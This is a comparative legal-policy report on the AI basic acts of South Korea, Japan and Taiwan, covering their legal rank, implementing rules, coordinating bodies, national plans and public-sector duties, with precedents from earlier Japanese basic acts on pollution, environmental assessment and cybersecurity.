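# What AI basic acts achieve before their implementing rules exist: South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

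## What a basic act is, and the three AI statutes

A basic act is a statute that sets out principles and government duties for a whole policy field and leaves most of the binding detail to later laws, decrees and guidelines. Basic acts are common in East Asia. Japan, for instance, has had one on science and technology since 1995 and one on the digital society since 2021. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the legislatures of South Korea, Japan and Taiwan each passed a statute of this type for artificial intelligence (AI), and all three were in force by late January 2026.

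The English names vary more than the originals do. South Korea's AI Basic Act and Taiwan's AI Fundamental Act have the same term in their titles, *gibonbeop* in Korean and 基本法 in Chinese. Korean translation guidelines prefer "framework act", although "basic act" is more literal, according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) has used "Fundamental Act" in the news release *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* and "Basic Act" on its web page *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*. Japan's AI Promotion Act doesn't have the term in its title but is structured the same way.

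### The form and its legal rank

Taiwan's act shows the form of a basic act most clearly because it contains little else. Article 4 of the official Chinese text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), lists seven principles, from human autonomy to accountability, that the government must follow when it promotes AI. Most of the other nineteen articles open with "the government shall" or the name of a ministry. The premier convenes a coordinating committee, which adopts a national programme for AI development, and no article contains a penalty.

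Japan's act has the same parts. The text, available in English as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), begins with basic principles and the responsibilities of national and local government. It then requires a basic plan, which needs a Cabinet decision, and sets up a headquarters made up of all the ministers and led by the prime minister. It also has no penalties. The Korean act has principles, a council and a plan too, but it also imposes duties on companies, some of them enforceable by fines. This makes it a hybrid of basic act and regulatory statute, and these duties and fines account for much of the difference between the three countries.

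None of the three acts ranks above other statutes. A legislature can amend or repeal a basic act like any other law, and South Korea's National Assembly amended its act twice before it took effect (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). A later statute that contradicts a basic act is still valid law. Basic acts differ from other statutes in that later laws are expected to follow them, and the three texts support that expectation in different ways and with different strength.

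Japan's AI statute is an example of a later law that follows older basic acts. Article 3 requires the promotion of AI to rest on the policies and principles in the basic acts on science and on the digital society. The Diet was free to depart from both acts but chose to tie the new one to them. Article 10 commits the government to take whatever legislative and financial measures AI promotion needs, without naming any.

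Taiwan's act goes further. Article 18 requires every government body to review the laws and measures it administers. Where these conflict with the act or leave a gap, the body must finish the necessary changes within two years of the act's entry into force, by January 2028. Until then, where existing rules don't cover an issue, the sector regulator (the authority responsible for a field such as finance or health) consults the central authority for the act and interprets the law in line with the act. The copyright specialist 章 (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, describes the effect as turning ethical guidelines into principles of state policy with legal status, which push regulators to start drafting operative laws. In Taiwanese usage, an operative law gives an authority powers and people rules to obey. However, the act sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

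Law.asia's *AI Basic Act* summarises Article 11 of the same act as giving new technologies and services precedence whenever AI laws conflict with existing legislation, provided that the seven principles hold. The Chinese wording is somewhat narrower. It makes the supply of new technology a priority when officials interpret and apply the rules, but it does not repeal anything. South Korea came close to adopting a similar clause. According to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), the responsible ministry wanted a declaration that AI should be allowed first and regulated later. The National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023, and the National Assembly removed it before passing the act.

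Chambers' legal guide *A Blueprint for AI Governance* points out that South Korean lawmakers may carry the AI Basic Act's definitions over into future amendments of other statutes. If they do, the wording chosen in 2024 for "AI" or "high-impact AI" will determine what those amendments cover.

### From statute to guideline

In South Korea, three kinds of instrument spell out how companies should apply a statute's principles. The highest is the enforcement decree, a presidential decree that is legally binding on the matters the statute leaves to it. Ministry notices rank below the decree. They are detailed rules that the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) issues under the statute or the decree, and they bind companies within the limits of the authority delegated to the ministry. Guidelines rank lowest and are official advice on how to comply. A company that ignores a guideline breaks the law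 only if it also breaches the statute, the decree or a notice. Companies still have good reason to read guidelines closely, because the ministry that writes them also decides whom to investigate.

The rule on foreign companies shows how much can depend on the implementing decree. Under Article 36 of the Korean act, an AI company without an address in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, written before the decree existed, could not give the size threshold because the statute does not set one. From the statute alone, a foreign company could not tell whether the duty applied to it. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives the decree's three alternative tests: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or an average of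 more than a million Korean users a day over the year's last three months. MSIT's guidelines address more detailed questions. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists their five subjects: how to tell whether a system is high-impact, what operators of such systems must do, impact assessments, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of advanced AI.

Taiwan's basic act gives duties to officials first and reaches companies through the rules they write. Article 16 requires MODA to produce a national risk classification framework, which each sector regulator must follow when it writes risk-based rules. MODA addressed version 1.0, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), to the sector regulators and offers it to industry and the public only as a reference. In *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, the ministry calls it a common language for communication between ministries.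 The framework itself therefore places no obligations on a bank or a hospital. Those will come when its regulator issues binding sector rules, and the power to restrict or ban an application comes from the regulator's own statutes, existing or new. Regulators must also help industries write their own guidelines and codes of conduct, the least binding measure.

Japan's AI Promotion Act leaves only two matters to cabinet orders, the rough counterpart of the Korean decree: the organisation of the headquarters and the date on which the later chapters took effect. No minister can use the act to write binding rules for companies. The basic plan directs ministries. Companies receive guidelines under Article 13 and "guidance, advice" under Article 16, and may decline to follow either.

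### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, after a committee had merged nineteen bills into one. The act was promulgated on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity, improve quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness.

Most of the act is industrial policy. The chapter on technology and industry has seventeen articles, covering subjects such as training data, start-ups and data centres, while six articles (31 to 36) set duties for companies. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, explains the mix as a bargain. By Park's account, MSIT mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and its officials hinted informally that they could not have won over civic groups and progressive lawmakers without some regulation. This is a participant's account, since Park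 advised against the EU-style approach while the ministry was drafting and draws partly on personal involvement, but it fits the act's emphasis on industrial policy.

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which are companies, individuals or public bodies that develop and provide AI, or that offer products or services using AI somebody else developed. People and firms that only receive such products or services are users and have no duties. The act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this potentially broader than the EU's AI Act, because a system apparently need not be on sale in Korea to be covered. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

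Operators must tell users in advance when a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and label generated output. High-impact AI means systems in listed areas, such as energy, health care and hiring, that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Operators must check beforehand whether a product is high-impact. If it is, they need a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records of all this. They need only "endeavor" to assess the product's effect on basic rights. Separate safety duties apply to systems above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Park criticises the statute for putting the high-impact duties on all operators alike, whereas the EU's law assigns different tasks to the developer of a system and the business that deploys it.

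MSIT administers the act. It can investigate, order a company to correct or stop a practice, and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000). According to Shin & Kim's summary, MSIT can fine a company directly for failing to give advance notice or to appoint a required representative, but for missing labels or poor risk management, it must issue an order before it can fine the company.

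South Korea's National Assembly passed amendments to the act on 30 December 2025, before it had come into force. Some of them, including a reorganisation of the national AI council, took effect with the act on 22 January 2026. Those that needed a revised decree, such as measures to promote AI in the public sector, were due to take effect on 21 July 2026, according to a Korean-language newsletter, Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

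### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the Japanese act on 28 May 2025. It became Act No. 53 of 2025 on 4 June, when its first two chapters, on principles and basic measures, took effect. The chapters on the basic plan and the headquarters followed on 1 September.

Article 1 treats AI as a fundamental technology for developing Japan's economy and society, and the whole act is about promoting AI's development and use. Article 3 adds the aims of keeping research capacity in Japan and making Japanese industry more competitive, and mentions national security. Harm comes up in one paragraph of that article, which names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of wrongful or careless use, and prescribes transparency and "other necessary measures" in response.

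Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or services and to anyone else who intends to use AI in a business, such as a shop that plans its orders with AI. These businesses are to endeavour to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. Readers used to AI regulation may find this odd, since it is a duty to use the technology. Businesses also "must cooperate" with the measures of national and local government. This is the only "must" for companies in the act, and no article attaches a consequence to refusing. Citizens are to endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI.

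No ministry acts as regulator. The headquarters coordinates policy, and the Cabinet Office provides its staff support. The provision closest to supervision is Article 16, under which the government analyses cases where the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, considers responses, and advises companies based on its findings. A supplementary provision calls for a review of the act in light of international trends and social change, but sets no date.

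### Taiwan's AI Fundamental Act

According to 章, members of Taiwan's legislature first proposed a basic act on AI in May 2019. The government's own draft came in July 2024 from the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body for research policy. MODA took over the legislative work in 2025. The Legislative Yuan passed the act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect when it was promulgated on 14 January 2026. The aims in its purpose clause include building a "smart nation", digital equality, fundamental rights, national culture and competitiveness.

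The science council is the central authority for the act, although MODA guided the bill to passage. MODA writes the risk framework and provides or recommends tools for evaluating AI systems. Sector regulators keep responsibility for matters within their remit, so binding rules will probably come from them.

The act mainly covers the government. Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, a tracker from the law firm White & Case, state that it imposes no obligations on the private sector. But Article 5 requires AI products and systems to carry clear precautions or warnings if the sector regulator, in consultation with MODA, finds them to be high-risk applications. Tseng and Cheng, in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, therefore tell clients to expect mandatory warnings in the future. The two readings are compatible because no company has to label anything until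 a regulator has made such a finding. MODA's framework likewise says that the regulator should require the businesses it oversees to add the warnings.

Article 17 similarly requires the government to clarify who is liable for high-risk applications and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance, but it gives an injured person no new claim today. The rule doesn't cover research until developers test a system in real conditions or use it in a product or service.

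### The three statutes compared

The table covers the statutes alone, without the decrees and frameworks under them.

| | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties on companies** | Notify users and label AI output; manage the risks of high-impact AI; take safety measures for systems above a compute threshold; appoint a local representative (larger foreign companies) | Endeavour to make active use of AI; cooperate with government measures | None that applies directly; warnings on products once a regulator finds them high-risk |
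| **Penalties** | Corrective orders; fines of up to 30 million won | None | None |
| **Risk categories** | High-impact AI, with ten listed areas and room for the decree to add more; separate rules for generative AI | None | "High-risk" applications, without a definition |
| **Provisions on advanced models** | Article 32, with the compute threshold left to the decree | None | None |
| **Deadlines for further rules** | None in so many words, but companies needed the decree by 22 January 2026 | None; a review clause without a date | Changes to existing laws and measures due by January 2028; no date for the risk framework |

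Taiwan's act requires almost nothing of companies, but it is the only one of the three with an express deadline, which gives regulators two years to act. South Korea hardly needed a deadline, because its act's start date put pressure on the ministry. Taiwan's act took effect at once, so without the two-year limit nothing would have forced regulators to act.

### Which rules are missing in each country

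South Korea passed its act in December 2024, and the government issued the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026. The main guidelines came out a day later. The act's duties on companies did not apply during those thirteen months, so no operator ever had to comply with the act without the decree. The delay did make it harder for companies to prepare. They had drafts to work from after September 2025, but the government issued the final decree only one day before it took effect.

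The duties in South Korea's act are in force, but the government is holding back the sanctions. When the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) opened the draft decree for comment in November 2025, it announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. By February 2026, Shin & Kim described the grace period as also covering investigations, except in very unusual cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. A company that fails to label its output today is in breach, but it will most likely not hear from MSIT before late January 2027.

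Taiwan's act operated as a bare statute from 14 January to 7 July 2026, when MODA issued version 1.0 of the risk framework. Until then, the act used the term "high-risk" but there was no official method for deciding what it covered. Most of the sector rules that would apply the new method to companies still do not exist. In the meantime, Article 18 lets regulators interpret existing law in light of the seven principles.

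The phrase "before their implementing rules exist" barely applies to Japan. The government deliberately relies on guidelines and plans no general binding rules under the AI Promotion Act, so companies have no pending decree to wait for. Their obligations under the act will be the same in five years as they are now, unless the Diet legislates again.

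## What takes effect at once: new bodies, national plans and duties on government

The coordinating bodies, national plans and duties on government in the three acts need no implementing rules. However, all three governments already had AI committees or strategies, so the acts did not necessarily cause the bodies and plans that followed them.

### Coordinating bodies

Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters dates from 1 September 2025. On 12 September it set up a council of ministries and an expert panel beneath it. The expert panel largely continues an older body, the AI Strategy Council, which Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired. Five members of the older council, including Matsuo, attended its fourteenth meeting on 2 June 2025 (内閣府, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). A year later Matsuo was chairing the new panel, and three of the other four were among the twelve experts at its sixth meeting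 (Cabinet Office, 2026).

The old coordinating council also helped to produce Japan's act. The science minister told the June 2025 meeting that the government had drawn on the council's interim report of February 2025 when it submitted the bill. The act added the headquarters, which makes the whole Cabinet responsible for AI policy.

South Korea's committee is also older than its act. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government launched a National AI Committee under a presidential decree in September 2024, three months before the National Assembly passed the act. President Lee Jae-myung's government replaced it with the National AI Strategy Committee in September 2025. The amendments of December 2025 adapted the act to the reorganised committee, which has had a statutory basis since 22 January 2026. Abolishing the committee now takes a vote of the National Assembly rather than just another presidential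 decree.

The Korean act also allows MSIT to designate an AI Policy Center to help develop policy and international norms, but does not require it to do so. By mid-2026 the government had not set one up.

Article 6 of Taiwan's act requires the premier to convene a National AI Strategy Special Committee of ministers, scholars, civil groups, industry representatives and the heads of local governments. It must meet at least once a year and whenever an emergency or major incident occurs. The Executive Yuan (Taiwan's cabinet) formed the committee in March 2026, according to *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026), an article sponsored by the law firm Lee and Li. The committee was publicly announced on 21 May and first met on 23 June, five months after the act took effect. *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* (陳, 2026) reported that the mayors of Taipei and Taichung, both members, did not attend.

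Tseng calls the committee the most structurally significant development of mid-2026, writing that the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), MODA and other agencies had worked under separate mandates and that the committee now sets priorities for computing infrastructure, data, talent and regulation together. This somewhat understates what existed before, because the Executive Yuan already had a "smart nation" steering group with four subgroups, two of them led by MODA, according to documents from the Control Yuan (監察院), which oversees the government. Unlike that group, the new committee has a statutory basis, a mandate limited to AI, and seats for local leaders and people outside government.

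### National plans

The Japanese Cabinet adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025, less than four months after the headquarters was created. AI had previously been part of a broader innovation strategy, and the old council was still discussing the AI part of the 2025 edition that June. The separate plan names the ministries responsible for each measure and, where several share one, usually marks a lead ministry. The headquarters follows up on progress and revises the plan, in principle every year. The first revision came sooner, with the Cabinet approving a second plan on 14 July 2026, as MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported.

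This speed left little time for consultation. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in June 2026 that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft. The group asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the government's AI guidelines. The law doesn't require a consultation on the plan.

In February 2026, about a month after the act took effect, South Korea's committee adopted an action plan with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to government bodies. A plan of this size takes more than a month to prepare, so most of the work must have been done while the committee was still based on a decree.

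At its first meeting, Taiwan's committee adopted in principle a national AI development guideline that the NSTC had drafted. Premier Cho Jung-tai set out a vision of "sovereign AI" built on local data and democratic values, with education, health care, finance and justice as the first fields of application, according to *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). *探究運用 AI 實現智慧國家之課責制度* (2025), by the auditor 邱, describes two earlier Taiwan AI Action Plans, one for 2018 to 2021 and another for 2023 to 2026. The second covers talent, industry, the operating environment, international influence and social questions. The guideline therefore arrived in the last year of an existing strategy, when the government would have needed a new one anyway.

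### What changed in Japan's second plan

The two Japanese plans have the same four parts: using AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it. The government's description of the risks changed a good deal from the first plan to the second. The first plan lists technical risks such as false outputs, social risks such as discrimination, crime and disinformation, and security risks such as cyberattacks. It presents managing these risks mainly as a way to calm public anxiety so that more people will try AI.

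*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026) focuses its discussion of risk on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The risks it lists include large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, uncertainty about who is responsible for an agent's actions, effects on employment, and cyberattacks that an agent conducts without human direction. Its passages on risk no longer mention discrimination, bias or the environmental burden, all of which the first plan listed, but the government still promises fairness and attention to human rights elsewhere in the document.

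On governance, the new plan introduces the phrase "responsible agile governance". It combines legal measures with technical controls built into AI systems and better management inside organisations. Several of the commitments under this heading are new:

- The government will continuously review its rules on AI, including the AI Promotion Act itself.
- The headquarters will collect information on incidents and technical trends and use it to encourage ministries to review their own rules.
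- Ministries will use highly capable AI models to search critical government systems for vulnerabilities.
- Citizens harmed by AI will get better access to public advice, and the government will help businesses set up complaint procedures.

The commitment to review the act matters most for binding rules. The first plan did not mention changing the act. The second puts this on the government's agenda but leaves the direction of any change open. In the second plan, the government also promises to review laws and guidelines so that ministries and society can adopt AI faster, so a review could add safeguards, remove obstacles to AI, or do both. Ministries' participation is also voluntary, since the headquarters only encourages them to inspect their rules.

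Such plans can be slow to resolve hard legal questions such as civil liability. In December 2025 the government promised to consider a suitable framework for damage caused by AI, with the economy ministry in the lead. In July 2026 it promised to "continuously examine" who should bear responsibility, with the Cabinet Office now in the lead. Neither promise came with a date or a draft law.

A measure on personal data moved much faster. Under the first plan, the data protection commission was to examine the rules on consent and aim to submit a bill early. By July, seven months after the plan, the Diet had passed Act No. 56 of 2026. This amendment waives the consent requirement when a business passes personal data to others solely for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics, and it creates penalties for breaking the conditions of the exemption. The plan may only have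 recorded a bill that the commission would have submitted anyway.

The government still presents the policy mainly as a way to promote AI. The opening page of a Cabinet Office slide deck on AI policy (July 2026) has four messages, none of which mentions risk: applying AI to social problems, adapting quickly to new technology, concentrating on certain types of AI, and training people and preparing data. On 10 July the headquarters also presented a draft strategy to support specialised AI in 19 fields, including drug development and police work, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026).

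### Budgets

None of the acts sets aside a sum of money. Under Article 9 of Taiwan's act, the government is to budget generously for AI "within its fiscal capacity", which leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. Under Article 10, it is also to publish a report each year on what its AI support has achieved, which is easier to check.

Taiwan's largest known sum for AI was announced before the act passed. According to Taiwan Today, Premier Cho had already announced NT$100 billion (US$3.3 billion) for AI infrastructure, applications and technologies such as robotics and quantum computing. At the committee's first meeting, the premier told ministries to carry out the new strategy through the AI New Ten Major Constructions, an existing infrastructure programme. The committee may improve how ministries divide the money, but the act did not prompt the government to spend it.

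Neither of Japan's plans states a total for government spending. The second plan includes a projection of tens of trillions of yen of investment in AI and semiconductors up to fiscal year 2040, but the figures combine public and private money. In November 2025, before South Korea's act was in force, President Lee announced 10.1 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget, about three times the 2025 amount.

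### The state's own use of AI

South Korea and Japan mainly push public bodies to use more AI. The Korean amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 require public institutions to consider AI products and services first when buying, and add support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The procurement rule creates demand for Korean AI companies as well as giving officials new tools.

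Japan's government offers its staff a generative AI service called GENAI. The first plan promised that ministries would soon have such a service and that senior staff would be encouraged to lead in using it. In the second plan, the Cabinet says 180,000 government employees are taking part and promises to extend the service to regional offices. It also calls for adding AI agents to GENAI and promises rules for public bodies that introduce agents, but those rules did not exist when it adopted the plan.

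Article 19 of Taiwan's act requires public bodies that use AI in their work or services to assess the risks, plan how to respond to them, and adopt rules for use or internal controls suited to the work. The article applies directly, without any decree, but the official text from Taiwan's Presidential Office sets no deadline for it. The two-year limit in Article 18 covers only the revision of laws and administrative measures.

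The premier filled this gap in May 2026. Agencies at all levels were to finish their risk assessments by July and have internal control rules within a year, according to Chung's (2026) Taipei Times article, *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*. MODA published its risk classification framework only on 7 July, so agencies that wanted to use it for their assessments had a few weeks at most. They already had MODA's AI handbook for the public sector, first issued in December 2024 with chapters on risk management and governance, and updated in February 2026.

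There appears to be no public count of the agencies that met the July date. The only detailed evidence on compliance comes from one city, and it is mixed. In August 2026 the ethics office of Taichung's housing authority used Google's Gemini to make a publicity image, and it included the national emblem of the People's Republic of China. *議員批公部門對AI使用缺乏完整管理與審核 中市數位局允訂《人工智慧作業指引》* (李, 2026) reports that city councillors then found that Taichung had no rules on officials' use of AI. The head of the city's digital bureau promised a first outline by the end of October and finished rules by the end of the year.

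Taichung could still meet the premier's one-year limit for internal controls. It is not known whether the city carried out a risk assessment by July. In 李's report of the debate, the councillors cited the Executive Yuan's guidelines on generative AI, MODA's handbook and the example of Taipei and New Taipei, which already had their own rules. They did not cite Article 19, which had been law for seven months and gave them a stronger argument than any guideline.

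Ministries did meet another deadline. When the Legislative Yuan passed the act on 23 December 2025, it also adopted resolutions that gave MODA and other ministries three months to assess AI's impact on human rights and related subjects. MODA's web page *AI Impact Assessment* gives 22 March 2026 as the release date, one day before the deadline. The reports cover children, human rights and gender. In the human rights report, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, MODA describes its work as a provisional stocktaking and leaves concrete measures to the responsible regulators. The reports changed no rules. The resolutions were also separate from the act, and the government could have carried out the same assessments without it.

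### How much the acts caused

The table separates what the governments had before from what the acts added.

| | Before the act | Added by the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan: coordination** | Expert council with the prime minister's participation | Statutory committee of the whole Cabinet; the expert council continues in a new form |
| **Japan: plan** | AI part of a wider innovation strategy | Separate plan that the law requires and the Cabinet adopts |
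| **South Korea: coordination** | Committee under a presidential decree | Statutory basis for the committee |
| **Taiwan: coordination** | Steering group on the "smart nation" | Statutory committee for AI, with outside members and at least one meeting a year |
| **Taiwan: plan** | Two AI action plans since 2018 | Development guideline that the committee must adopt |
| **Taiwan: state use of AI** | Guidelines and a handbook | Legal duty to assess risks and adopt rules |

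The middle column has few gaps, which is the main reason to think that much of this would have happened without the acts. Before the acts, Japan already had its experts, South Korea its committee and Taiwan its action plans. South Korea and Taiwan also made their big budget announcements before their acts were in force. All three governments see AI as vital to their economies, and a government with that view will coordinate its AI policy with or without a statute. South Korea comes closest to a direct test of this, because two successive governments ran a national AI committee before the act applied.

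The argument for the acts is that they make national AI planning more lasting and regular. A strategy that depends on a prime minister's interest can lapse when that interest fades, but Japan's headquarters must have a plan and Taiwan's committee must meet every year. Japan's arrangement began under Ishiba and has so far survived one change of leader. His successor, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, used it to produce a second plan ahead of schedule. In South Korea, Lee's government replaced the decree-based committee set up under Yoon, though it kept a national committee for AI. The comparison is weak evidence for the acts, since Ishiba and Takaichi belong to the same party and Yoon and Lee to opposing ones.

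Deadlines seem to have mattered more than the new bodies. Taiwan's ministries delivered the impact assessments within the legislature's three-month deadline. The government is now working to the two-year limit for revising laws. The NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang, referred to that limit in September 2026 when explaining how the government would build risk management and data governance, as Newtalk (2026) reported. Where an act set no date, progress has depended on the executive. Article 19 had been in force for four months before the premier gave agencies a date for their risk assessments, and South Korea's AI Policy Center, which the government has no duty or deadline to set up, did not exist by mid-2026.

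The acts probably had little effect on whether the three governments coordinated their AI policy, and more effect on how hard that coordination will be to stop. Taiwan's duty on public bodies is the clearest addition, because guidelines alone had left each agency free to do nothing. Its value depends on whether anyone checks that agencies comply. Shortly before the committee's first meeting, 再米 (2026) argued in *政府AI治理應明定權責與補救程序* that the division of work among ministries must become procedures that ordinary people can understand, so that they know who is responsible. For that, people would at least need to know whether an agency has assessed its AI systems, but Article 19 does not require agencies to publish their assessments.

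## How earlier basic acts became binding rules

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had basic acts on other subjects long before they passed one on AI, and several of these led to rules that companies had to obey. The delay varied widely. Japan passed the first follow-up laws to its 1967 pollution act within ten months, while Taiwan took more than fifteen years after its 2004 communications act. Elsewhere, Peru has followed an AI law of general principles with a detailed regulation, and a Canadian AI bill lapsed before it became law.

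A fair comparison measures the time from when a basic act becomes law to when a new duty applies that an authority can enforce against a company. The duty has to be new because older statutes already regulated many of the same companies.

### Japan's pollution laws

According to 矢作, a scholar of pollution policy, in *1970年代日本の産業公害規制政策に関するノート* (2006), air pollution in the industrial city of Yokkaichi and a protest movement in Mishima and Numazu did much to bring about the Basic Act for Pollution Control. The protests, in 1963 and 1964, stopped a petrochemical complex at the planning stage.

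The government promulgated the act on 3 August 1967. Its original text, *公害対策基本法* (1967), has much in common with today's AI Promotion Act. Businesses were responsible for preventing pollution and cooperating with government measures, and residents were to try to help. The act created a conference of ministers under the prime minister and a council of up to twenty experts, and it required the government to report to the Diet every year. It contained no penalties. However, Article 10 went further than anything in the AI Promotion Act. It required the government to regulate air and water pollution, for instance by setting standards for businesses to observe.

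Another clause, which caused years of argument, required protection of the "living environment" to be in harmony with the sound development of the economy. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *厚生白書（昭和43年版）* (1968), a white paper, stressed that this limit did not apply to human health, whose protection was absolute. Critics still took the clause to mean that industry came first.

Japan already had some limits on factory pollution before its basic act of 1967. A 1962 law required plants in designated areas to meet smoke standards and let officials order improvements. Other statutes protected designated rivers and coastal waters. Prompted by the basic act, the Diet passed a stricter air pollution law and the first national law on noise on 24 May 1968. The air law allowed the government to designate an area before factories moved in, linked emission limits to chimney height, and covered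 car exhaust. Both laws took effect that December, but the factory rules still applied only in designated areas. A planned law on compensation and disputes took longer because the ministries could not agree on it.

The larger change came in the "Pollution Diet", a special session from 24 November to 18 December 1970. The Diet passed all fourteen bills the government submitted. They extended controls on air and water pollution to the whole country, let prefectures set stricter limits than the state, and required businesses to help pay for public anti-pollution works. The Diet also removed the clause on economic harmony, which is absent from the English text of the amended act published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told the Diet that growth was a means to human welfare and that the old wording had confused the means with the end.

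Political pressure to act on pollution built up in the late 1960s and 1970, although the worst harm had begun much earlier. A hospital reported the first cases of Minamata disease, a mercury poisoning caused by a chemical factory's waste, in May 1956, and the health ministry had counted 111 patients by 1960. In *公害国会の見取り図*, a study of the 1970 session, the political scientist Mori cites research showing that the national newspapers largely ignored the disease until the government officially blamed the factory in September 1968. Victims of four pollution disasters filed lawsuits between 1967 and 1969. In 1970 opposition parties campaigned together for a special session, and left-wing governors and mayors were adopting tougher rules than the state's. On 18 July smog injured about 5,200 people in Tokyo, according to a chronology by Saitama Prefecture. Satō set up a pollution headquarters at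 the end of July.

Mori also discusses the scholar Matsuno's argument that American pressure was decisive. The Nixon administration was concerned about how pollution-control costs would affect international competition, and its statements coincided with Satō's sudden order to create the headquarters. But the timing is equally consistent with the smog or the opposition's campaign having prompted the order.

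The bodies that the basic act had created then proved useful. The conference of ministers met seven times between August and October 1970 to work on the bills, while 24 officials from 14 ministries negotiated the details in the new headquarters. Mori warns against giving the conference too much credit, since Japanese governments often set up such meetings. Goto (2023), in *環境庁設立史 第1部 公害対策本部設置へ*, attributes Japan's later success against pollution to the 1970 laws and the Environment Agency, which opened in July 1971 to enforce them.

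### Japan's environmental impact assessments

The Basic Environment Act of 1993 replaced the pollution act. According to the Ministry of the Environment's *The Basic Environment Law*, the Diet passed it unanimously on 12 November and it took effect a week later. It set out principles and responsibilities and required a national environment plan, which the Cabinet first adopted in December 1994. It also required the state to promote environmental impact assessments, in which a developer studies the likely harm from a dam or an airport before building it, but it placed no new duty on developers.

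The government had already introduced environmental impact assessments for public works in 1972. It submitted a general bill in 1981, but industry objected and the bill failed in 1983. A year later the Cabinet adopted the procedure as administrative rules without the force of law. The Ministry of the Environment's *Environmental Impact Assessment in Japan* describes how these rules fell short. Officials could not oblige a developer to follow the procedure, and a bad result did not have to affect the permit. Developers usually began the assessment when the design was almost complete. The environment minister could comment only if the ministry issuing the permit asked for an opinion, and that ministry often wanted the project to go ahead.

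The 1993 act led to a review of this system and then to the *Environmental Impact Assessment Act*, which became law on 13 June 1997. According to The Japan Times' *Lower House approves environmental impact bill* (1997), the bill would make the Cabinet's informal rules of 1984 tougher and legally binding. The act covered thirteen types of project, and authorities could now refuse a permit on environmental grounds. The duties applied from June 1999, more than five years after the basic act and fifteen after the Cabinet's rules.

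Resistance to this law had weakened by the time it passed, partly because the main business federation and the power companies had fallen out with the trade ministry, their old ally against the Environment Agency. No disaster or court ruling forced it through. By the mid-1990s, Japan was also the only member of the OECD, a group of rich democracies, without a general statute on environmental assessments, which the United States had required since 1969.

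### Japan's cybersecurity laws

Japan's *Basic Act on Cybersecurity* of 12 November 2014 provided for a national strategy and a strategic headquarters, which began work in January 2015. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and railways, were to try to protect their systems on their own initiative. For more than a decade, the policy relied mainly on voluntary information sharing.

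Japan's Diet passed two laws on "active cyber defence" on 16 May 2025. Since 1 October 2026, designated infrastructure operators have had to register important computer systems and report certain attacks. They have six months to register existing systems, according to *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the security company Recorded Future. The police and the armed forces may also now break into an attacker's server and disable it before it does damage, TV Asahi reported on 1 October. New powers to collect and act on communications data will follow in November 2027.

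The duties came almost twelve years after the basic act. In mid-August 2026, the official explanations, the reporting forms and the list of exemptions were still drafts open for comment, according to a client newsletter from the law firm Miyake & Partners. Companies had about six weeks left to prepare. South Korea's AI companies had been in a similar position the previous winter.

The immediate prompt was the National Security Strategy of December 2022, which called for active cyber defence, including closer information sharing with companies, and for capabilities at least equal to those of the leading Western countries. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, links this aim to a long-recognised weakness in Japan's ability to strike back at attackers. Attacks in Japan also played a part. Government slides on the new laws list attacks on an Osaka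 hospital, which had to suspend services in 2022, and on the port of Nagoya in 2023, as well as thefts from the space agency and the government's own cybersecurity centre. The Nagoya attack came after the strategy, so it can only have strengthened the case for an existing plan.

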